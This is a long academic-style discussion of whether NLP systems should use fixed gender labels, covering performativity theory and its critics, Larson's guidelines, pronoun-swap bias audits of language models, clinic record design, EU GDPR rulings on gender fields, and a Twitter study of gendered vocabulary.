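Ochs's account fits the overlap between women's and teenagers' vocabulary in the blog study by Argamon and colleagues, if those words index a confiding stance that both groups took more often. A classifier can still use this kind of indirect link to predict gender. If most people who confide in a blog are women, it can guess from confiding language that the blogger is a woman, but its accuracy will fall in settings where women don't take that stance more often than men.

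### The argument against fixed labels in NLP

Larson brought performativity into NLP ethics as one of several views of gender that a researcher might adopt. In his account, people perform gender in response to norms, which constrain their performances and are also reinforced by them. He suggested that this view would suit a study of how trans communities use language to resist the folk view of gender, or of people who adopt another gender's ways of communicating without identifying as trans.

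The criticism of gender labels combines Larson's formulation with the sociolinguistic work. It has seven premises and two conclusions:

1. Communities have norms about how women and men should write, and people reward or penalise writers accordingly.
2. Most features of a text index a stance or role, and index gender only through it.
3. The same person takes different stances for different audiences, in different genres and under different norms.
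4. Gender consists of repeated acts, including acts of writing, and there is no prior gender for them to express.
5. A system that stores one fixed gender label per person treats gendered differences in writing as signs of a stable property of the writer.

*Conclusion A:* A fixed label misdescribes how language and gender relate.

6. People read text that label-based systems write or select, and that text follows existing gender norms.
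7. People learn what others expect of women and men partly from the text they read.

*Conclusion B:* A system that uses a fixed label helps to reproduce the norm.

Premises 1, 3, 6 and 7 are empirical. Researchers could test premise 3, for example, by collecting one person's messages to several audiences. Premises 4 and 5 are conceptual. Premise 4 concerns what gender is, which no count of pronouns could confirm or refute, and premise 5 interprets the assumptions built into a dataset or model. Premise 2 is mixed, because indexing belongs to a theory of meaning that has observable consequences, such as men using *wa* when they want to sound gentle.

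Conclusion A doesn't depend on premise 4. If the way people write depends on stance and setting, a model that treats their writing as a sign of a stable trait is wrong, even if everyone does have a stable gender. Premise 4 leads to a stronger version of the conclusion, that there is no stable gender for the label to record. Much of the philosophical controversy over Butler concerns this stronger version, and an NLP researcher can remain neutral about it.

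A defender of labels can challenge premise 5. Researchers who report how often a classifier matches bloggers' profiles are describing a correlation and need not say what causes it. This is a good defence of a carefully worded result, but it doesn't help someone who applies the classifier to a new kind of text and records the output as the writer's gender, since that use assumes the correlation still holds when people write something other than blogs.

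Conclusion B is separate from A. An unused classifier may misdescribe gender without affecting anyone's expectations, while a program that writes greeting cards could reproduce a norm even if it describes current averages perfectly. A text generator with no gender labels can also repeat norms from its training data. So to blame the label, critics need evidence that using it makes the output more conventional than leaving it out would.

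### The two models in mathematical form

The disagreement becomes more precise when we write each position as a probability model. Let *g* be a person's gender label. The fixed model is

*P*(text | *g*),

which means the probability that someone with label *g* writes a given text. The performative model adds the audience *a*, the genre *r* and the norms *N*ₜ in force at time *t*:

*P*(text | *g*, *a*, *r*, *N*ₜ), where *N*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*N*ₜ, texts written at time *t*).

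The function *U* represents how people revise their expectations after reading what others write. The fixed model has no such function, so in that model nothing people write can change the relationship between gender and language.

Consider Maria, who sends a client an email ("The revised schedule is attached.") and then messages her friends ("That schedule nearly killed me!"). Suppose that a classifier looks only for exclamation marks, and that its training data contains equal numbers of messages by women and men, with these invented percentages:

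| | Work email | Group chat |
|---|---|---|
| Women's messages that contain an exclamation mark | 10% | 70% |
| Men's messages that contain an exclamation mark | 10% | 70% |
| Where the women's messages come from | 20% | 80% |
| Where the men's messages come from | 60% | 40% |

Women and men use exclamation marks at the same rate in each setting, but the women in the data chatted more, so 58% of their messages contain one (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 70%), compared with 34% of the men's. The fixed model uses only these totals. It gives Maria's chat message, which has an exclamation mark, a 63% probability of being by a woman, or 58/(58 + 34), and her email, which has none, a 39% probability, or 42/(42 + 66). So it labels her "female" in the chat and "male" at work, and its developers would count the second label as an error about Maria. If the model also used the setting, the exclamation mark would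 provide no further evidence about her gender.

Norms can also create real differences within a setting. Suppose Maria's colleagues start calling women, but never men, cold when their emails lack a friendly touch. Maria and the other women begin ending emails with "Thanks!", and soon 40% of women's emails contain an exclamation mark, while the men's rate stays at 10%. Punctuation now predicts gender at work. In the fixed model, this difference is a fact about women, while in the performative model it is a response to *N*ₜ and may disappear if the colleagues stop complaining. Meanwhile, a new employee reads a month of office email and concludes that women there are supposed to write "Thanks!", which is the step *U* represents.

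Much of this is compatible with ordinary statistics. A team can add audience and genre as inputs, record when each text was written, and retrain the model as habits change. The performative model still contains *g*, so in this form the criticism is a reason to build a better model of gender and language, which might still use gender labels.

Butler's stronger claim changes the status of *g* itself. Let *h* be the full history of a person's gendered acts and of other people's responses to them. If gender is nothing over and above that history, then *g* is only a summary of it, *g* = *s*(*h*), and

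*P*(next text | *h*, *g*, *a*, *r*, *N*ₜ) = *P*(next text | *h*, *a*, *r*, *N*ₜ).

The label *g* adds nothing once the history *h* is known, just as a cricketer's batting average adds nothing once you have the score from every innings. The label is useful when the full history is missing, but it needs updating as the person continues to act. The equation isn't evidence for Butler's argument, because it follows from defining *g* as a summary of *h*. The disputed claim is that *h* includes everything there is to a person's gender.

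### Felt identity

Two people could have always lived as men and have identical outward histories, even though one of them has known privately for years that she is a woman. If *h* contains only outward acts and responses, the stronger claim implies that both people have the same gender. Many trans people would say this is plainly wrong.

Jay Prosser made an objection of this kind in *Second Skins* (1998), a study of transsexual autobiographies. He argued that theorists had turned trans people into symbols of gender's fluidity, although many transsexual people do not want to be such symbols. Using Austin's vocabulary, he wrote that some seek to be constative, meaning that they want simply to *be* women or men. He also criticised Butler's discussion of Venus Xtravaganza, a trans woman in the documentary *Paris Is Burning* who hoped for surgery and was killed before the film was finished. In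 Prosser's view, Butler found subversive value in the mismatch between Xtravaganza's body and her gender, which had put her in danger.

Julia Serano made a related argument in *Whipping Girl* (2007). She proposed that people have a "subconscious sex", a deep sense of which sex their body should be, and that social pressure does not create it. Her own sense of being female persisted although everyone around her treated her as a boy. If repeated acts under social norms were enough to produce a gender, it is hard to see why hers did not make her a man. Serano later attacked the slogan "all gender is performance", which is cruder than Butler's thesis, but the difficulty applies to performativity too.

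Butler has partly conceded this criticism. In a 1999 preface to *Gender Trouble*, they wrote that they would discuss transgender and intersex lives if they rewrote the book. In a 2014 interview with the website The TransAdvocate, they said they had never meant that a felt sense of gender was unreal, and that they should have paid more attention to how people experience their bodies. In *Who's Afraid of Gender?* (2024), a book about political movements against "gender", Butler acknowledges that trans and materialist critics have made parts of the early theory questionable.

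A defender of the stronger claim could count private thoughts and feelings among the acts in *h*, which would give the two people in the example different histories. The claim would then be much less informative, since almost any theory of gender could agree that gender depends on everything a person has done, thought and felt. A more promising reply is that a felt identity may itself form through social life, in ways a person can neither choose nor undo. That would explain why the identity feels fixed but not why Serano's formed *against* the expectations around her, and the theory of performativity has no detailed answer to that question.

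The objection weakens premise 4, but it gives little support to gender classifiers. A trans woman who has told nobody may write exactly as her colleagues expect a man to write. Her gender is stable but her prose does not reveal it, so inferring it from her prose would still be a mistake. Serano's view is a reason to ask people their gender, as Larson recommends.

If genders can be "neither true nor false", as Butler concluded in 1988, it is unclear what a chatbot gets wrong when it calls a trans woman "sir". Butler's position in the 2014 interview is that we owe it to people to recognise the gender they declare, whether or not science finds anything innate behind it. This suggests that misgendering is wrong because it fails to treat someone properly, even if the chatbot has not misreported any hidden fact about them. A developer could accept this account without deciding between Butler and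 Serano.

### The body

Most earlier feminists had treated sex as biological, but Butler argued in *Gender Trouble* that society constructs sex too. Nussbaum agreed that societies could have classified bodies in other ways, and that prejudice has distorted much supposedly scientific research on sex differences. But she thought it much too simple to say that power is all there is to the body. Humans don't have the bodies of birds or dinosaurs, she argued, and this shapes what they can do. She added that women need particular nutrition in pregnancy, and that female athletes were right to demand research on their own injuries.

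Butler's 1988 essay says that the material side of the body is real but distinct from the process by which bodies acquire cultural meaning. It adds that nobody within a culture can know sex apart from gender, since people always meet bodies that others have already interpreted. *Bodies That Matter* takes up the question at length and argues that power limits from the start what can count as a viable sex. *Who's Afraid of Gender?* proposes that nature and society shape bodies together. Bone strength, for example, depends on both hormones and how much exercise a society encourages girls to take.

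These replies answer the charge that Butler thinks bodies are imaginary. They don't fully answer Nussbaum, who asked for a detailed account of how bodily differences and culture interact and found only abstract statements. They also don't refute Byrne. His definition of a woman does not mention femininity, so he could agree that people produce femininity through repeated acts. Butler and Byrne are partly explaining different things.

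For most NLP work, little depends on the outcome, because premises 1 to 3 concern writing and not bodies.

### Agency and political change

Nussbaum also asked how people could resist social forces that produce the self completely, since nothing in them would seem left to do the resisting. She pointed out that babies are born with desires for food, comfort and mastery of their surroundings, and argued that such desires help to explain how people become moral and political agents. The plausible part of Butler's view, that adults treat babies differently according to their supposed sex, is compatible with this.

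Butler's answer comes from Derrida. Lloyd explains that, for Butler, agency is possible within citation because people must keep repeating norms and can repeat them differently. This explains how change is possible without a self that stands outside society, but not why a particular person would want to change anything. Nussbaum's claim that infants have desires of their own seems a better starting point for explaining that. The NLP argument is compatible with her claim, because a writer with pre-social desires still has to use words that others understand.

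Nussbaum accused Butler of *quietism*, or giving up on large-scale change. She read Butler as offering only small acts of parody within a system that would never improve, and compared this to telling slaves that they could mock slavery but not end it. Feminists had changed the law on rape and sexual harassment through organised campaigns. The charge of quietism is unfair to at least some of Butler's work. In 1988, Butler had warned against a politics restricted to individual acts, and wrote that changing social relations means changing the dominant social conditions behind those acts. Butler also chaired the board of an international gay and lesbian human rights organisation in the 1990s. Still, the emphasis on drag and parody in *Gender Trouble* makes Nussbaum's reading understandable.

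Her most important objection is that performativity provides no basis for deciding which norms to resist. She observed that justice has the same structure as gender in Butler's theory, because children learn it through repeated acts and others penalise them when they refuse to share. Yet few people would want to subvert justice. A law student could use the same ideas to mock anti-discrimination law or to justify resisting taxes. Butler had conceded in 1988 that people could use the theory for conflicting political strategies.

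Butler responded to this kind of criticism in *The Question of Social Transformation*, an essay collected in *Undoing Gender* (2004). Butler wrote that people need norms to live well and to know how to change society, but that norms can also do violence to people, and justice then requires opposing them. This supplies a standard for deciding which norms to resist, namely those that make some people's lives unliveable. But the standard comes from a view about justice and violence, and it does not follow from the claim that repeated acts produce gender.

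The NLP argument has the same gap. Conclusion B is that a system helps to reproduce a norm, which is not yet a criticism. An email assistant that teaches people to answer politely also reproduces a norm, and few would object. To show that a developer should stop using gender labels, a critic must also show that the norms harm people or that the labels do so directly.

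## The case for keeping gender labels but saying what they measure

A researcher can accept much of the performative argument and still need to record gender. A team that wants to know whether its chatbot serves women worse than men must know which of its users are women. Larson's four guidelines are meant to help researchers use gender labels responsibly.

### Three views for different purposes

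Larson describes three views of gender and the kinds of study each would suit. He thinks the folk view could suit a study of how people's own ideas about gender relate to their language, and the performative view suits research on resistance to gender norms. The third, the trait-inventory view behind the Bem Sex Role Inventory, assumes two genders and scores people by how closely they fit the traits typical of each. A company that sells climbing gear could use such scores to look for independent, athletic customers without needing to know whether they were men or women. But customers would first have to fill in a questionnaire, so a team that has only their reviews couldn't use this method.

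Larson thinks none of these views is correct for every purpose. Byrne and Butler would presumably both disagree, since each argues for an account that doesn't change with the purpose of a study. Larson doesn't have to settle their dispute, because a study only needs to define its own variable. A researcher can say that "gender" means the option a blogger picked from a menu, and leave open what makes someone a woman. Larson's treatment of the folk view is less convincing. A researcher studying people who believe that men are naturally blunt has to record that belief but doesn't have to share it.

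### The four guidelines

Larson's guidelines apply whichever view a researcher takes:

1. State the theory of gender behind the research question.
2. Use gender as a variable only when the question requires it.
3. Explain how the study assigned a gender to each person or text.
4. When asking people for their gender, respect the difficulty they may have in answering.

A researcher can state a theory of gender in a sentence or two, by quoting a published definition or by saying what "gender" measures in the study. In the restaurant reviews, "male" means a first name that birth records list more often for boys than for girls. The advice to leave gender out is for researchers who ask for it out of habit and are later tempted to compare the women's answers with the men's. Larson thinks the best way to resist that temptation is not to ask about gender.

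Most of his detailed advice is about how researchers assign labels. If the labels came with the data, as they did in the corpus that Koppel and colleagues used, researchers should report whatever they know about where the labels came from and admit the limitation. If users chose the labels on a website, researchers should consider who left the field blank, who might have given a false answer, and whether trans users had an accurate option. Researchers who judge gender themselves should publish their instructions and measure how often two people who follow them agree.

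No way of asking about gender works well for everyone. Offering only two options leaves some people without an answer, and adding "other" can insult them. A long list may reveal that the study is about gender, which can change how participants behave. A text box lets people use their own words, but the researcher then has to sort the answers.

Larson used an open text box for gender in a study published in 2016. He grouped the answers "F", "Fem", "Female" and "female" as Gender F, and "Cis Male", "M", "Male" and "Masculine" as Gender M. He calls this "denaturalizing" the categories, because the unfamiliar names remind readers that a researcher created the groups. He concedes that he still ended up with two genders, as in the folk view, but points out that readers can see how this happened and criticise it. The published list of answers probably helps readers more than the new names do, because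 without it most would take "Gender F" to mean "women".

A reviewer of Larson's paper objected that its advice to avoid gender might discourage people from checking their systems for bias. Larson replied that gender is a necessary category for such checks, so his guidelines allow it, but that anyone who expects to run one should follow the other guidelines from the start. This is a good answer for teams that plan an audit, but it doesn't help a team that first suspects a problem after two years and has no record of gender. That team could ask a sample of volunteers to state their gender. Inferring it from names would be quicker but would understate any gap between women and men.

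### Self-identification and performativity

Larson calls self-identification the "gold standard" for gender labels. Asking people respects their autonomy, and he thinks researchers can usually rely on the answers. But in studies of how people treat each other, such as whether a teacher treats girls and boys differently, a researcher may need to know which gender the teacher takes each pupil to be. Larson also accepts that two people can give the same answer and mean different things by it. A 76-year-old woman who has always lived in the United States may not understand "female" in the same way as a 20-year-old who recently moved from Turkey to Germany.

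Critics of fixed labels can recommend self-identification and also appeal to performativity, but the two fit together awkwardly. Suppose a classifier labels Maria's office email "male" and she objects that she is a woman. The natural reason to believe her is that she knows her own gender, while the classifier guessed. But on Butler's account, Maria has no gender prior to her acts for her to know about. Her email and her objection are both gendered acts, so it isn't obvious why the objection should count for more.

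One solution is to treat Maria's answer as settling how others should classify her, rather than as a report of an inner fact. Names already work like this: if a colleague calls her Mary and she says "It's Maria", nobody asks for evidence. In Austin's terms, "I'm a woman" would be closer to a promise than to a description. It would still depend on norms, because Maria can only place herself in a category that other people recognise. Her answer counts for more than her email about the schedule because she has a right to a say in how others classify her, and she wasn't exercising that right in the email. This fits Butler's later view that we owe people recognition of the gender they declare.

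The combination has drawbacks. Self-identified labels no longer measure an underlying trait, so a classifier that matches 80% of them predicts only what people say about themselves on a particular form. Each answer is also given at a particular time, so the team should store its date, the question and the options. If a trans woman selected "male" in 2019 and "female" in 2024, both answers would count as correct when she gave them, though she may say that she was a woman all along. The hardest case is a trans woman who has told nobody and still selects "male", because her label is correct if a declaration is what makes it so, but wrong on Serano's view.

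A team can avoid most of these problems by not taking a position on why Maria has authority over her label. Serano would say that Maria knows her gender best, and Butler would say that it is hers to declare, but both would tell the team to ask her. Their difference matters if a researcher wants to explain why people who call themselves women write as they do. Byrne would reject Serano's and Butler's reasons, because a sincere answer can be false under his definition.

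### Swapping "he" for "she"

Teams can run some bias checks without asking anyone's gender. Suppose that a company uses a language model to score job references from 0 to 100. An auditor takes 1,000 references and makes two copies of each, identical except that one uses "he" and "his" and the other "she" and "her". The model scores both. If *s* is the score, the average difference is

Δ = (1/1000) Σ [*s*(reference *i* with "she") − *s*(reference *i* with "he")].

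If Δ is −3, replacing "he" with "she" lowers a candidate's score by three points on average. Comparing real women's and men's references would not isolate this effect, because the candidates would also differ in jobs and experience.

The method comes from *audit studies* of employers, in which researchers send near-identical job applications under different names. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) explains that if two candidates differ only in gender or race, that difference must be why an employer treats them differently. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, used a related comparison to define fairness for computer systems. They call a decision about someone fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group.

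Audits of language models have produced mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit with over 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white female-sounding names. In another audit, the models' advice disadvantaged women's names. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically reliable effect. Switching between rating and ranking applicants mattered about as much as changing the names.

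### Can an auditor change gender alone?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that no one can change a person's sex while holding everything else fixed. They use "sex" to mean the social grouping, so their argument applies to what other writers call gender.

Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments the gap vanished, because women had applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's diagram of the case, one path runs directly from sex to admission and another runs through choice of department. To find the direct effect of sex, a researcher imagines sending every applicant to the mathematics department and changing only the sex on the form.

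The calculation requires *modularity*, the assumption that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption fails for social categories, and they use religion to explain why. Sunday Mass is part of what Catholicism is, rather than an effect of it. If all Catholics gave up Mass and went to synagogue on Saturdays, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it means now. A researcher therefore can't remove such practices one by one and measure the effect of the Catholicism that remains.

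They argue that sex works in the same way. More men than women apply to study mathematics, people associate the subject with men (it is "a male-y thing", in their phrase), and these facts help make the social categories what they are. These patterns also explain why sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is irrational and unkind, but attached earlobes have no wider social meaning. If schools steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would begin to resemble sex discrimination. A model that separates sex from its social patterns therefore leaves out what makes sex discrimination worth detecting.

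Hu and Kohler-Hausmann direct this argument at causal diagrams and mention audit studies only in passing, as something researchers usually misinterpret. But Alex's review shows how the argument applies to text. Suppose an auditor wants to change only the author's gender, and signs one version "Anna" and the other "Adam". If both mention "my husband", Adam is in a same-sex marriage and Anna isn't. If Adam mentions "my wife", the auditor has changed the spouse's gender too. The same words can also mean different things depending on the person's gender. In a job reference, "took two years off to raise a child" may suggest a routine career break after "she", but unusual devotion or a lack of ambition after "he".

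Weinberger (2023) gives the best reply in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. An audit study changes a *signal* of race, such as the name on a résumé, without having to change anyone's race. Likewise, an auditor who replaces "he" with "she" only has to find out how the model responds to the word, not imagine how the candidate's education and career would have gone if she had lived as a woman from birth. Weinberger writes mainly about race but notes that the problem also arises for gender. Weinberger also holds that this analysis is compatible with the view that race is a social construct.

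Researchers can also define a category as a summary of many attributes and social relations. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) treats race this way and gives a mathematical account of what an audit study estimates under that definition. This answers the objection that a social constructionist can't make sense of audits at all, though the account assumes that the résumé contains every attribute that affects the decision.

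Both replies still need social theory. A name may also suggest someone's age or class, so the auditor has to argue that employers respond to it as a sign of race. Weinberger accepts that this depends on sociological and moral questions as well as causal ones. From the critics' side, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* similarly argues that empirical tests of discrimination are possible but rest on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. The three-point drop is the effect of "she" in a job reference, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that this is not the effect of womanhood apart from everything else about women's lives. Since the pronoun has no bearing on how well someone would do the job, the company has good reason to fix the model.

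If audits measure cues, a result for one cue may not hold for another. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts that asked three language models for medical, salary or legal advice. They signalled the user's race and gender in several ways, including a first name, an earlier conversation and an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male". For each prompt, they measured how far the cue shifted the model's answer from its answer with no cue. They then calculated the correlation between the shifts for different cues, where 1 means that the shifts rose and fell together perfectly.

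In tests of race cues, different lists of first names had almost identical effects, with a correlation of about 0.99, although the lists had few names in common. The effects of names and explicit statements of race were less closely correlated, at 0.84. The correlation was 0.98 between different races signalled by the same kind of cue, compared with 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same race. Tonneau and colleagues report similar results for gender.

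The high correlation between races does not show that the models treat them equally, since two sets of salary recommendations can rise and fall together while one is always $5,000 lower. So the researchers also compared outcomes directly. They found little or no average difference between Black and white users when the cue was a name, but often found one when it was an explicit statement. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the difference depended on the cue. An auditor should therefore try several cues and name them in the result, because "replacing 'he' with 'she' lowered scores by three points" is a safer claim than "the model is biased against women".

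Swap audits also miss some ways a system can disadvantage women. A model that penalises career breaks equally for everyone would give both copies of a reference the same score, yet it would reject more women if women take more breaks. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* describes an alternative audit that measures how real groups fare with the natural differences between them left in place. That kind of audit needs people's gender, and the best way to get it is usually to ask them.

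### Replacing one field with five

Saying what a label measures also affects how an organisation stores it. A clinic might have a single field, "gender: M/F", that its software uses for everything. Sam, a patient there, is a trans man who has a cervix. If his record is marked "M", the software never sends him an invitation for cervical screening. If it is marked "F", he gets the invitation, but the software uses feminine endings for him when it translates his letters into French and calls him "she" in messages to other doctors.

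The clinic could record five things separately.

| Field | Entry for Sam | Task that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns to use | "he" | Writing about Sam to another doctor |
| Grammatical form | Masculine | Writing to Sam in French |
| Stated identity | "Man" and "trans", with the date he answered | Checking whether the clinic's chatbot serves some groups worse than others |
| Gender perceived by others | "Woman", according to a receptionist who took his call | Studying whether staff treat callers differently |
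| Relevant anatomy | Has a cervix | Inviting him for screening |

None of these entries can safely replace another. A patient who uses "they" in English might prefer feminine endings in French, and neither choice shows whether the patient needs screening. The receptionist guessed Sam's gender wrong, but a study of how she treated him should use her guess. The guess belongs in that study's dataset, labeled with her name or a code, not in Sam's medical record.

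Many tasks need none of the five. An appointment reminder can begin "Hello Sam". Even in French, a writer can often avoid choosing a gendered ending. "You are registered" is "Vous êtes inscrit" to a man and "Vous êtes inscrite" to a woman, but "Votre inscription est confirmée" ("Your registration is confirmed") works for anyone.

The new design creates a privacy risk. Anyone who sees both "he" and "has a cervix" can guess that Sam is trans, so the program that writes letters should have access to his pronouns but not his anatomy. Old records are also hard to convert. An "M" from 2015 could be Sam's own answer or a receptionist's guess, and the clinic can't work out five entries from it. The clinic would have to ask its patients again, and it should keep using the old field for screening until they have answered the question about anatomy, because a blank entry could cause it to miss a cancer.

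Finer categories of stated identity also make comparisons less precise. Suppose that the clinic's chatbot misunderstands 20% of all requests, and that 100 patients who describe themselves as neither men nor women send one request each. At that error rate, the margin of error for the whole group is about 8 percentage points. If those patients use five different labels, with 20 people each, the margin for a single label is nearly 18 points. Combining the labels restores the precision but can hide a problem. If the chatbot misunderstands 40% of requests from the 20 patients who call themselves agender (having no gender) and 15% from the other 80, the combined rate is 20%, the same as the rate for all requests.

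The clinic could collect requests for several years or interview agender patients about the chatbot. It could also run a swap audit, because an auditor can write thousands of test requests that signal an agender patient even if the clinic has few such patients. The results would show how the chatbot responds to those signals, but not how well it handles the requests agender patients actually send. If the clinic combines labels in a report, it should list the answers it combined, as Larson did.

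### Two EU rulings on gender fields

In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled twice on gender fields under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a purpose and to keep it accurate.

*Mousse contre Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2025), case C-394/23, was about whether a railway company needed its customers' titles. SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, made every customer choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". The association Mousse complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021. Mousse went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

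SNCF Connect wanted the titles so that it could follow convention when addressing customers. The CJEU held on January 9, 2025 that this did not make them necessary for selling a ticket. The company could use "generic, inclusive expressions" instead, according to the Court's press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025). SNCF Connect also argued that it needed to know customers' gender for night trains with carriages reserved for one gender, and for helping disabled passengers. The Court answered that the company could limit the question to customers who wanted those services.

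The GDPR also lets companies process data for a "legitimate interest", which can include marketing. Here too the Court thought that customers' names were probably enough to personalise a message. It did not accept that social custom made the titles necessary. It also held that a customer's right to object later does not affect whether the company needed the data.

The Conseil d'État applied the ruling on July 31, 2025 and annulled the CNIL's decision. The court explained in its announcement, *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory*, that customers who like to be called "Madame" can say so in an optional field, so the company doesn't need a compulsory one. *Mousse* concerned a compulsory question, and the CJEU assumed that customers had not consented to the processing, so the ruling does not ban gender fields.

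The CJEU considered the accuracy of a gender entry in a public register on March 13, 2025, in *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025). VP, an Iranian, had obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 by relying on his transgender identity. His medical certificates stated that he was born female and had a male gender identity, yet the asylum register listed him as female. In 2022 he asked the asylum authority to correct the entry, but it refused because he had not proved he had undergone surgery.

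The Court's press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), explains that whether data is accurate depends on why it was collected. If the register's purpose was to identify VP, the gender entry would appear to refer to his lived gender identity, not the one he was assigned at birth. The Court left it to the Hungarian judges to check the purpose. It held that an authority must correct inaccurate gender data and may never demand proof of surgery. It also held that Hungary could not refuse a correction on the grounds that it had no legal procedure for recognising trans people's gender.

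This is close to Larson's position, because nobody can judge whether a gender label is accurate without knowing what it is for. President Trump's order of January 2025, by contrast, sets one definition of sex for all federal forms. Under *Deldits*, an authority may still ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence", so simply stating a gender might not be enough. The Court's example of such evidence is a medical certificate, which may include a psychiatric diagnosis.

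Neither case involved labels that a program had inferred, and the GDPR has separate provisions for scientific research. Still, a restaurant company that stores "male" with Alex's account to choose between "sir" and "madam" would struggle to explain why it needs the label. The clinic has a better reason to ask Sam about his anatomy, if it asks only patients who might need screening. It could make the question about pronouns optional.

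Courts may not all follow *Deldits* in the same way. EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, argues that a Hungarian ruling, which treats the birth registry as the only lawful source of data about sex, is in tension with the CJEU's case law. Its proposed solution, much like the clinic's, is to let the birth registry keep a person's "sex at birth" while identification databases record the person's current sex or gender identity.

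## Does writing reveal a stable gender?

The argument against fixed labels depends partly on an empirical claim, that the same person writes differently for different audiences, in different genres and under different norms. To compare this with the opposing view, suppose that a researcher gives every message a score for how closely it resembles women's writing in some large collection. In each setting *s*, such as work email or a group chat, the researcher calculates the gap

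*D*ₛ = (average score of women's messages) − (average score of men's messages).

If writing reveals a stable gender, *D*ₛ should be above zero and about the same size in every setting. Maria's writing can still be livelier with her friends than with her clients, as long as men's writing changes by about the same amount. On the performative view, *D*ₛ should be large in settings where people expect different things of women and men, and close to zero where they expect the same.

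| What changes | If writing reveals a stable gender | If gendered writing follows norms |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's audience | Her writing differs from men's by the same amount as before | The difference depends on what the new audience expects of women |
| The genre | A classifier still works once it allows for the genre's usual style | A classifier fails if the genre demands the same of everyone |
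| Ten years pass | The same features still mark her writing as a woman's | Different features may do so, or none |

Researchers who would keep gender labels but state what each one measures don't have to choose between these predictions. They expect accuracy to vary with the proxy used for gender and the kind of text, so they want studies to report both.

### Grouping Twitter users by their words

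Bamman and colleagues tested whether women and men each have a single style. They collected 9.2 million tweets that people in the United States posted between January and June 2011, and labelled each user with the gender more common for that first name in Social Security records. The sample had 14,464 users, 56% of them labelled male. Few of the names were ambiguous. For the median user, 99.6% of people with that name in the records had the gender that the user was labelled with.

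They first trained a conventional classifier on the 10,000 most common words and word-like items, such as emoticons. For users outside the training data, its output matched the label 88.0% of the time, compared with 56% for always guessing "male". A 12% error rate still means mislabeling about 1,700 of the 14,464 people.

The researchers then grouped users by vocabulary instead of gender. They had removed some men at random so that there were equal numbers of women and men. Their program randomly assigned each user to one of twenty groups, or *clusters*, and calculated the average word use in each. It then moved every user to the cluster with the most similar average, recalculated the averages, and repeated these steps until the clusters stopped changing. The researchers ran the program 25 times from random starts and kept the result that best fit the data.

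They checked the gender labels only after the program had formed the clusters. They reported seventeen clusters, leaving out three with fewer than 100 members, and in fourteen of the seventeen at least 60% of the members had the same gender label. A split this uneven would very rarely occur by chance, even in the smallest reported cluster, which had 198 members. The program had no information about gender, yet its clusters were closely related to it, which is good evidence that gender and vocabulary are connected.

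But the clusters do not fit a single scale from male to female. The table shows how many words of two kinds each group used per 100 words.

| Group | Dictionary words | Pronounceable words not in the dictionary, such as "haha" |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 74.2 | 3.55 |
| All men | 74.9 | 3.35 |
| Cluster C14 (90% women) | 75.6 | 1.93 |
| Cluster C11 (74% men) | 69.0 | 11.2 |

On average, men used slightly more dictionary words than women. Cluster C14, whose typical words include "hubs" (husband) and "recipe", has the highest proportion of women, but its members used more dictionary words than the average man. Cluster C11, which has features of African-American English, is mostly male, and its members used far fewer than the average woman. The two clusters differ by 6.6 words per 100, over nine times the difference between women and men overall.

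Other averages reverse in the same way. Men swore more than women overall, but a cluster of software developers that was 85% men swore less than the average woman. Men also named more people, teams and products overall. But women in clusters about sport, politics and technology named more than the average man did, so subject matter probably explains much of the difference.

Bamman and colleagues counted 1,242 men in clusters dominated by women and 1,052 women in clusters dominated by men, together about 18% of the people in the reported clusters. The researchers argue that there are many ways to be a man or a woman in writing, so these people are not statistical noise. They suggest names for some of the styles, such as "politico" and "sports fanatic".

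This is strong evidence against a single female style and a single male style, but much weaker evidence against a stable gender. A woman who always tweets about ice hockey has an unusual interest for a woman in this sample, but her gender need not be less stable. The program also combined each person's tweets and assigned the person to one cluster, so the study could not show whether anyone changed style for different readers.

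### Friends and the "house of mirrors"

Bamman and colleagues also compared users' language with the gender of their friends. They counted two users as friends if each had addressed a tweet to the other, with at least two weeks between the tweets. They then divided the women into ten equal groups by how strongly the classifier rated their language as female. The average woman's friends were 77% female in the top group and 40% female in the bottom group. Similarly, men's friends were 78% male in the group with the most typically male language and 49% male in the group with the least.

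The study found that a woman's writing provides further information about her friends even once we know she is a woman, so gender alone can't determine both how people write and whom they befriend. The researchers favour the explanation that people adapt their language to their audience, so a woman who talks mostly to men writes more as they do. But a hockey fan might tweet about hockey and meet more men through it without adapting her style to anyone. People may also choose friends who already write like them. The study measured friendship and language over the same six months, so it can't show which influenced the other.

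Mistakes in the name-based labels could also produce this pattern, but they probably explain little of it. A man with a typically female name would be labeled a woman, but might write like other men and have mostly male friends. Suppose that 100 of the roughly 640 people in the bottom group were really men, and that their friends were 33% female, the average for men in the study. The friends of the other 540 would still be only about 41% female.

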